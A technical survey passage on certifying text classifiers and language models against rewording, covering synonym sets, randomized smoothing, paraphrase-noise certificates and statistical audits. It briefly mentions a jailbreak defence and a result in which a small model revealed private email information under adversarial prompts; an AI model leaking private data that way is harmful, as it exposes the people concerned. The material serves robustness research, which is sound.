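A hand-written set can include more than synonym substitutions. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a small language in which a user writes the set as a list of rules. Each rule has a pattern to match, the permitted replacements, and a maximum number of uses. Two rules may not alter the same piece of text. For example, if one rule replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two adjacent vowels, and each may apply once, then "This house is nice" has six versions, including the original and "This huose is pleasant".

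In one experiment on the sentiment of film-review sentences, the rules allowed up to two deletions of common words such as "the", two duplicated words and two synonym swaps. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on every variant to get the exact robust accuracy, which was 42.4% after ordinary training and 59.8% after their best training method. Estimating the second figure with a gradient-guided attack gave 69.8%, ten points too high. Checking every variant soon becomes impractical, however. A 56-word sentence had at most 68,002 variants with four deletions and two swaps, but a 300-character text had more than 20 billion with four deleted letters and one mistyped letter.

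One could write a rule that turns "The bank rejected X" into "X was rejected by the bank", but covering the passive in general would take many such rules. Simple rules can also break a sentence. In an example from the paper, deleting a common word turns "They are at school" into "They are school". If the list of deletable words included "not", the same rule could reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Certifying by counting shared words

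Interval bounds require access to the network's layers and work poorly on large models. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the text. To make each copy, it replaces every word with a random word from that word's noise list, which contains up to 100 words linked to the original by chains of synonyms. The noise lists are separate from the synonym lists, which define the substitutions the adversary may make.

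If an adversary changes "great" to "good", the vote draws from the noise list for "good" instead. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share 90% of their words. The two votes then differ only on draws from the other 10%. For word i, let qᵢ be the smallest share that its noise list has in common with the list of any permitted synonym. If the adversary may change all L words, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

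Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L.

Q is the worst-case total variation distance between the two distributions of random sentences, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. The winning label can lose up to Q of the vote while the runner-up gains up to Q, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2Q. With two changeable words and an overlap of 0.9 for each, Q is 0.19 and the lead must exceed 0.38. A vote of 70% to 30% is enough, but 65% to 35% is not.

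Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is possible from the votes alone. Their certificate, unlike the latent-space certificates for images, applies directly to a deployed classifier, because the classifier can take the vote around any sentence it receives.

The method works on long texts because many overlaps are exactly 1. When a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, those words all share one noise list, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. If a text instead had 100 changeable words with an overlap of 0.99 each, Q would be 0.63 and no lead would be large enough.

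The same chains limit how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Jia and colleagues considered giving all chained words the same vector, which would guarantee robustness without any proof. In their lists, this would have merged 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Ye and colleagues used different lists, but very long noise lists also lowered accuracy. On IMDB, lists of 20, 100 and 1,000 words gave certified accuracies of 65.6%, 81.2% and 65.1%. Ordinary accuracy was about 88% for the two shorter lengths and 67.5% for the longest.

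With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.4%. For the same type of small network, Ye and colleagues measured 81.2% with their method and 79.7% with interval bounds. Their figure for interval bounds is higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had reported, probably because the synonym lists differed. Certified accuracies over different synonym lists can't be compared.

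### Insertions, deletions and large language models

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words. It describes each change as a new word order combined with new word vectors, and adds random noise to both. With BERT on IMDB at the lowest noise level, certified accuracy was 89.6% for swaps, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions. SAFER scored 86.4% for swaps in the same comparison. These percentages have no stated radius, and certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. For insertions, the radius is partly a distance between word vectors, which does not convert directly into a number of inserted words.

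All these scores are now of historical interest, since they describe small networks and BERT. A more recent method, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), counts edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces any word. It takes a vote over copies of the text with most of the words randomly deleted. Deletion alone covers all three kinds of edit, because the original and edited texts become identical once the edited word is deleted.

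Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9. A replaced word survives in a tenth of the copies, so one replacement takes at most 0.1 of the vote from the winning label, and r replacements take at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. Even when the vote is unanimous, the method can certify at most six replacements, because 0.9⁷ is below ½. Longer texts remain recognisable after more deletion, and AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. Yelp reviews average 134 words, of which about 13 remain at a rate of 90%. Deleting 97.4% of a 500-word review also leaves about 13 words, and raises the limit to 26 replacements.

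Huang and colleagues tested the method on Yelp and IMDB reviews, spam and unreliable news. On Yelp's five-star ratings, the average certified radius was 0.99 edits, compared with 0.75 for a fixed deletion rate, with misclassified reviews counted as zero. Accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% without smoothing. They report that the median number of texts inside a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This count is a poor measure of robustness to rewording, because replacing just one word in a 134-word review, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, gives about 6.7 million texts, nearly all of them nonsense. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

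*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) returns to word swaps but applies them to a large language model, ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then hides random words, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting sentences by meaning, and takes the vote within the largest group. It certified an average of 1.58 swaps for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

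These radii are better read as estimates than as proofs. The bound contains a factor for the worst effect a swap can have, which Wang and colleagues approximate from the vote by assuming independence. Their proof treats the word that fills a gap as unrelated to the hidden word, but a synonym depends on the hidden word. The radius also applies to the shortened text, although a swap in the full text could change which words remain. Finally, the stated guarantee covers every swap, not just synonyms. Replacing "five" with "six" in a mathematics problem usually changes the correct answer, so a model that solves both versions cannot have a true radius of 1.

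### Five rewordings of one sentence

This example shows how much a synonym set leaves out. Suppose a customer writes, "The bank rejected my application because I missed one payment," and five people reword it. The synonym lists, invented for this example, allow "lender" for "bank", "declined", "refused" or "denied" for "rejected", "implementation" for "application", "since" for "because", "skipped" for "missed" and "instalment" for "payment". The last column counts whole-word edits, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

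| Rewording | In the synonym set? | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declined my application because I missed one payment. | Yes | 1 |
| The lender refused my application since I skipped one payment. | Yes | 4 |
| The bank turned down my application because I missed one payment. | No | 2 |
| My application was rejected by the bank because I missed one payment. | No | 6 |
| I missed one payment. That's why the bank rejected my application. | No | 11 |

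The synonym set contains two of the five rewordings. It excludes "turned down" because that replaces one word with two, and it excludes the passive and the split sentence because they change the word order. Longer word lists would not add any of these three. A certificate for one edit covers only the first rewording. A certificate for 11 edits would cover all five, but 11 edits are also enough to replace the whole ten-word sentence with an unrelated one.

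In half of the set's 128 sentences, the bank rejects an "implementation". That word can reasonably replace "application" in some software manuals, but not in a letter about a loan. A language-model filter like the one Jia and colleagues used may exclude this substitution.

### What each kind of set does better

People can inspect a synonym set before they trust it. In the lists that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours and the rest have at most eight each, which makes at most about 205,000 entries in total. A team could read them all, though this wouldn't reveal every problem that depends on context. A paraphraser has no such list, because it produces a new set for each input. If a probability threshold defines the set, anyone with the same version of the model can still test exactly whether a sentence belongs to it, but there is no such test for a set defined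 by a latent ball.

Certificates based on interval bounds cover every member of a synonym set because their boxes are built to contain all the permitted words. A box around a sample of embedded paraphrases may leave some out. The counting argument in SAFER also relies on knowing the synonym lists. A list of paraphrases offers the same certainty only if it is short enough to check in full.

Synonym sets also depend on models. Their lists come from word vectors, and a different vector space or similarity threshold would have produced different lists. But once published, the lists stay the same when the model changes. If a language model also filters the swaps, its version and threshold are part of the set's definition.

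Synonym sets also take less computation to use. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the search for bad swaps took more than three hours on the same reviews, though their training took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues prepared 1,000 noisy copies of a text about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method, mainly because they used synonym lists instead of filling gaps with a language model. Noise from a paraphraser would also be slow, since each vote would require a newly generated sentence.

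Neither kind of set reliably preserves labels. In the Text-CRS experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the texts that had fooled classifiers in word-level attacks. It considered 73% of them similar in meaning to the originals, and 58% of those made by swapping synonyms in news articles. These texts came from searches for failures, so they may not be typical of a synonym set, and ChatGPT's judgements may be wrong. But robustness tests depend on texts like these. The rule-based experiments also include a swap from "a dream cast" to "a dreaming casting", which is barely English.

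A paraphraser can use context, so it has a better chance of avoiding "implementation" in a sentence about a bank. It can also make sentences passive, split them and replace single words with phrases. Its set could contain all five rewordings in the table, depending on its training data and the rule that selects its outputs. But its rewordings may also omit the missed payment or add a reason that the customer never gave. Someone can fix a bad swap in a synonym set by deleting the entry, whereas correcting a paraphraser means retraining it or filtering its outputs, and either may remove good rewordings too.

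A synonym certificate is therefore most useful as a minimum standard. One ordinarily trained classifier labelled a review negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "discovered" replaced "found". A classifier that fails on such a harmless swap is not robust to rewording, and showing this doesn't require a paraphraser. A classifier that passes may still fail on other rewordings, because synonym sets include no passives, split sentences or new phrases. A learned set is the better threat model for those changes, provided that people have measured its coverage and checked its labels.

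### Combining the two

A synonym set can serve as the fixed fallback alongside a learned set. The results for the two sets do not determine the result for their union. If 70% of inputs are certified over the synonym set and 60% over the learned set, the share certified over both, and so over the union, could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Reporting all three figures would show whether failures come from the word lists or the paraphraser.

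Even the union may omit simple combinations. It contains "The bank declined my application because I missed one payment" and may contain the passive "My application was rejected by the bank because I missed one payment". It need not contain "My application was declined by the bank because I missed one payment", which makes both changes. To include such sentences, one can apply the word lists to every paraphrase. If S(x) is the learned set and W(x′) is the synonym set of a paraphrase x′, the larger set is

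W(x) ∪ {x″ : x″ is in W(x′) for some x′ in S(x)}.

If S(x) is a list of 100 paraphrases, software can compute interval bounds over the synonym swaps of each one. This would take about half a second per input at the speed that Jia and colleagues measured for their small network. Zhang and colleagues used a similar combination to train models against string transformations, searching over deletions and duplications and using interval bounds for synonym swaps. They did not apply it to a paraphraser, so it is unknown how many inputs the combined method would certify. A paraphrase with the wrong meaning would also add all its synonym variants to the set.

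## What does a certificate from paraphrase noise guarantee?

SAFER can certify a vote over random synonym swaps because it can use its word lists to calculate how much the randomly altered copies of two sentences overlap. A paraphraser could generate the copies instead, including changes that no word list contains. A vote over these paraphrases might support any of three guarantees.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it needs |
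|---|---|---|
| Latent certificate | The vote over rewordings of x has the same winner wherever the centre of the latent noise lies in a ball | The original x at prediction time |
| Overlap certificate | The votes over rewordings of x and over rewordings of x̃ have the same winner | A bound on how much the two distributions of rewordings differ |
| Average bound | The classifier is right on at least a stated share of random rewordings | Independent samples |

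The latent and overlap certificates apply to the vote, so a deployed system has to generate and classify many rewordings of every input. Neither certificate guarantees the answer of the underlying classifier h on any single rewording. The average bound applies to h itself and requires no extra computation at deployment.

### Latent noise around a known original

As with images, the latent certificate covers a vote that a deployed system can't take. Let v be normal noise with standard deviation σ in every latent coordinate, and let H(u, x) be the label that h(g(u + v, x)) takes most often. The certificate that Wong and Kolter compute guarantees, with high probability, that

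H(u, x) = H(0, x) for every u with ‖u‖ < r.

But a system that receives only x̃ = g(u, x) returns H(0, x̃), which need not equal H(u, x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h sorts customer messages into travel and billing, and wrongly files every sentence with the word "overdue" under billing. Given "The train is late", the paraphraser writes "overdue" in 10% of its draws. Travel gets 90% of the vote, and with σ = 1 the certified radius is 1.28. The rewording "The train is running behind schedule" has a code of length 1, which is within that radius, so travel is guaranteed at least 61% of the vote around that code. But that vote still consists of rewordings of "The train is late". When the paraphraser receives the longer sentence itself, it may write "overdue" in 60% of its draws, and the deployed classifier then wrongly returns billing even though the certificate is valid.

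The gap would close if g(v, g(u, x)) and g(u + v, x) had the same distribution over sentences for every u in the ball. Training could penalize violations, but a small average penalty would not rule out large violations for some sentences. An approximate match is enough if there is a proven bound on the difference. In the train example, if no event's probability differs by more than 0.10 between the two distributions, travel keeps at least 51% of the deployed vote.

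Another option is to map every input to a standard wording first. If a function c returns the same sentence for x and x̃, the system can classify c(x̃), and both inputs get the same answer. The noise then contributes nothing, and the hard part is showing that c returns the same sentence for all rewordings of an input. One can also drop the vote and certify h directly by running it on every member of a short list of rewordings. This certifies h(x̃) for each listed x̃, and nobody needs to know x when the user types x̃.

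### Comparing the rewordings of two sentences

The overlap certificate avoids the gap because each vote starts from the sentence that the system actually receives. Let P be the paraphraser's distribution p(y | x) over rewordings of x, let Q be p(y | x̃), and let d be the total variation distance between them. Suppose that label a wins the vote around x and that b is any other label. If A and B are the sets of rewordings that h labels a and b, then

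Q(A) ≥ P(A) − d and Q(B) ≤ P(B) + d,

so Q(A) − Q(B) ≥ P(A) − P(B) − 2d.

Label a therefore also wins around x̃ if its lead around x exceeds 2d, the same condition as in SAFER. With a vote of 98% to 2%, the lead is 0.96 and d must be below 0.48. Since no lead can exceed 1, the condition cannot be met when d is 0.5 or more.

The overlap is the sum, over all sentences, of the smaller of each sentence's two probabilities, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap. The next table shows an invented paraphraser with four possible outputs.

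| Output | From "The train is late" | From "The train is running behind schedule" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is delayed. | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The train isn't on time. | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The train is overdue. | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The train is behind time. | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The overlap is 0.7, so d = 0.3 and the lead must exceed 0.6. The lead in a 98% to 2% vote exceeds this threshold, but the lead in a 75% to 25% vote does not.

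### Why long rewordings barely overlap

Real paraphrasers can produce far more than four outputs, and small differences in probability at each word add up. Suppose a rewording involves n independent choices between two words. For each choice, the paraphraser picks the first of the two 60% of the time when starting from x and 40% of the time when starting from x̃.

| Independent choices | Total variation distance |
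|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.84 |

Ten such choices use up almost all of the 0.48 limit, even though every sentence involved may have the same meaning. Details that the paraphraser copies can increase the distance even more. If one user writes "Jon", another writes "John", and the paraphraser always keeps the spelling it receives, no output can come from both inputs, so the distance is 1.

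A higher temperature brings the distributions closer. In the two-word example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the distance for one choice from 0.20 to 0.10, and lowering it to 0.5 increases the distance to 0.38. But a higher temperature also makes improbable words more common, including words that change the meaning, so the vote may become less decisive.

Normal noise on images has a related problem when its strength depends on the input. In 2021, Súkeník and colleagues found that in high dimensions the noise level can vary only slightly between inputs. The reason is that a small difference in standard deviation separates two normal distributions much more in high dimensions. If they have the same mean and one has a standard deviation 10% larger, their total variation distance is about 0.05 in one dimension and about 0.87 in 500, the number of latent dimensions in Wong and Kolter's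 CIFAR10 model. Their prior network sets a different scale σ(x) for each input, so the latent distributions for an image and its foggy copy could be this far apart even before the decoder receives the two different pictures.

### Can one bound the distance for a paraphraser?

For a known pair of sentences, estimating the distance is straightforward if the model's probabilities are available. One samples rewordings y from P, scores each under both distributions, and averages

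max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)),

whose expected value is d. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 1,000 samples, the sample average plus 0.04 is an upper bound on d at 95% confidence.

Samples without their probabilities may tell us almost nothing about how much P and Q overlap. If P and Q are the same distribution, spread evenly over a billion sentences, two batches of 1,000 samples will almost certainly have no sentence in common. The batches would also have no sentence in common if P and Q didn't overlap.

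A certificate also needs a bound for every x̃ that a user might type, and sampling can't provide one for sentences nobody has listed. SAFER gets its bound from the word lists. A paraphraser would require bounding the output of a large network over all permitted inputs, and the verification tools that worked on small image classifiers are far from handling networks that large.

One way around this is to define the set by the distance d. The perturbation set of x then contains every sentence x̃ whose rewordings lie within a distance of 0.48 of the rewordings of x, and a vote of 98% to 2% certifies all of it. Because the distance is symmetric, a certificate computed at x̃ also covers x. To check whether the set covers what people type, a tester could estimate d for held-out human rewordings and report how many fall inside. Given the calculations above, I expect few long rewordings to fall inside.

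Differences between the two sets of rewordings matter only if the classifier can detect them. Applying the same function to both sets can never increase the distance between them, so if the system removes capitals and punctuation before it runs h, differences in those no longer count. The same holds for random functions, so rewording every sentence a second time cannot increase the distance and may reduce it. However, each further round of rewording is another chance to change the label.

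Some defences take such a vote without trying to bound the distance. Semantic smoothing, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 against jailbreaks, rewrites a prompt in several ways that should keep its meaning, then combines the model's responses. The evidence for such a defence is how often known attacks succeed against it. This can be good evidence, but it doesn't bound how often a new attack could succeed.

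### What 980 agreements in 1,000 show

The average bound is much easier to obtain. Suppose a paraphraser generates 1,000 independent rewordings of x, and h gives 980 of them the same label as x. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the true rate of agreement at which 980 or more agreements would have a 5% chance, which is about 97.1% here. So, with 95% confidence, h gives the same label as x to at least about 97.1% of the paraphraser's rewordings of x.

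This bound doesn't cover the worst rewording. The test has already found up to 20 sentences on which h fails. Even 1,000 agreements would give a bound of only 99.7%, which still allows for the single failure an adversary needs.

The average bound still limits how probable a bad rewording can be. If h fails on a rewording whose probability is at least τ, its overall failure rate is also at least τ. A failure rate below τ therefore means that h does not fail on any rewording in the threshold set, and this can be shown without listing them. Establishing such a rate at 95% confidence takes 299 samples without a failure for τ = 0.01, and about 66,000 for τ = e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005). So a random test can certify the worst case over probable rewordings, but many human rewordings are far less probable than either threshold.

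Agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels. If 5% of the paraphraser's outputs deserve a different label from x, a classifier that gives 98% of the outputs the same label it gives x must be wrong on at least 3%. Someone has to check the labels of the sampled rewordings before the bound can be used to measure accuracy.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Several recent certificates for language models are average bounds. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying the distribution of prompts. The user describes possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be questions and whose edges might link questions with related meanings. The program samples random parts of the graph, turns them into prompts, checks each of the model's responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of the behaviour being tested.

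Two of their results certify that a system is unreliable. For driving scenes with right turns in the rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance, at 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. A user could also write a program that defines a distribution of rewordings, and other people could read it to see which rewordings the percentage refers to.

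Chaudhary and colleagues argue that methods which analyse a network's internals don't scale to modern models and need access that companies rarely give. They conclude that statistical certification provides the strongest guarantees attainable in real deployments. This is reasonable for very large prompt spaces but too strong as a general claim. When the set is a list of 100 rewordings and the model's output is deterministic, running the model on all 100 gives a worst-case guarantee over the list without access to the internals.

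A bound can also average over inputs as well as over changes to them. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to a prompt's format, invisible characters, markup and typing errors, but not rewordings. They first certify single examples. An example passes if the model's preference for the correct answer is large enough, compared with the shifts that random changes cause, that the answer should stay correct for at least 90% of changes. If s of m examples pass, a new example with a random change gets the correct answer with a probability of at least

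(1 − φ) · (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)),

or zero if this is negative. Here φ is the permitted failure rate of 10%, and the statement has a confidence of 1 − ψ = 95%.

The number of examples limits this guarantee. Even if every example passes, the guarantee can't exceed 68% with 30 examples, 75% with 70, or 86% with 1,000. The paper describes a separate set of 30 examples for this step, but its published averages for Qwen-3-8B match the formula with the 70 test examples per task.

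Zhou and colleagues raised their guarantees by estimating the average shift that the changes cause in the model's outputs and subtracting it. For Qwen-3-8B, the share of examples that passed rose from 9.4% to 55.7% for format changes and from 32.4% to 63.8% for text changes. The guarantees for new examples rose from 2.0% to 37.9% and from 19.0% to 42.8%. These numbers are conservative, since the model almost always answered the passing examples correctly under fresh random changes. The single-example certificates also rely on ranges estimated from sampled changes, so the 90% is not a strict proof.

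### Moving to another paraphraser

An average bound for one paraphraser's rewordings may not hold for another's, or for people's. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, prove how much of the bound carries over. They test whether a language model's support for correct answers to related questions falls after further training on debate transcripts. A rewording of a question counts as a failure if the loss of support, relative to the model's gain on the training task, exceeds a threshold.

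The audit has two stages. A search first tries 100 varied rewordings of each question and stops at the first failure. If it finds none, the audit draws fresh, independent rewordings. After t of these without a failure, the share of rewordings that pass is at least

η^(1/t)

with confidence 1 − η, as in a coverage test without a miss. At 95% confidence, 100 clean samples give a bound of 97.0%, nearly the same as 980 successes in 1,000. The auditor may look at the bound after every sample and stop at any time, because a single failure sets it to zero. That suits an audit that tolerates no failures, but it discards information, since 99 successes in a fixed sample of 100 would still support a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 95%.

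Wang and colleagues use independent calls in the second stage because a model that writes 100 rewordings in one response will tend to make them differ. Those rewordings are not independent samples, so the formula does not apply. The audit draws its test rewordings from two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, and takes the lower of the two bounds. This bound holds for both models with no loss of confidence, because it can be too high only if the worse model's bound is too high.

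The search found many failures that average accuracy did not reveal. A model with 20 billion parameters failed at least once on 103 of 222 questions about stories after training on transcripts in which one debater tried to mislead, compared with 90 after training on honest transcripts. Yet the model trained on the misleading transcripts was more accurate on the questions in their original wording.

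For a new source of rewordings, the bound falls by the total variation distance between the new distribution and the audited one, or a mixture of the audited ones. If L is the audited bound and r is this distance, the share that passes under the new source is at least

L − r.

With L = 0.97 and r = 0.10, this is 87%. The proof uses one half of the overlap argument, since no event's probability can change by more than r.

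The audit doesn't estimate r, and r may be large for rewordings. Suppose two paraphrasers are identical except in 20 places, where each chooses between two words. If one picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time, the distance between them is already 0.63, which would reduce the bound from 97% to 34%. If a paraphraser always punctuates correctly and a group of people never does, the distance between them is 1 and there is no guarantee. The theorem is therefore most useful for mixtures of the audited paraphrasers, where r is zero, and for small changes to one of them.

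### Proofs over a declared list

A finite list of rewordings permits a worst-case statement. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches formal proofs to the steps that surround a language model and checks them with the program Lean. One type of certificate bounds how far a text's embedding can move under any meaning-preserving change from a declared list.

This certificate limits how far any listed rewording can move a query's embedding. It guarantees the label only if the nearest point where the classifier would change its answer is farther away than that limit. Suppose no listed rewording moves the embedding by more than 0.35. If the nearest such point is 0.40 away, the answer is the same for the whole list. If it is only 0.10 away, the certificate is still correct, but the answer may change. The proof makes the result easier for others to check, but the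 result still covers only the sentences on the list.

Lean also cannot check whether the listed sentences mean the same thing. Koomullil states this as a named assumption, a "paraphrase oracle", so readers can see that the certificate depends on a judgement about meaning. If the list includes "The drug is safe to take with alcohol" as a rewording of "The drug is safe to take with wine", the proof will still pass the check.

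Koomullil also tested whether embeddings move further for edits that change the meaning than for edits that keep it. They did for only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98 to 100% of long paragraphs. For most of the short queries, a region large enough to contain the rewordings that keep the meaning could also contain sentences that need a different answer.
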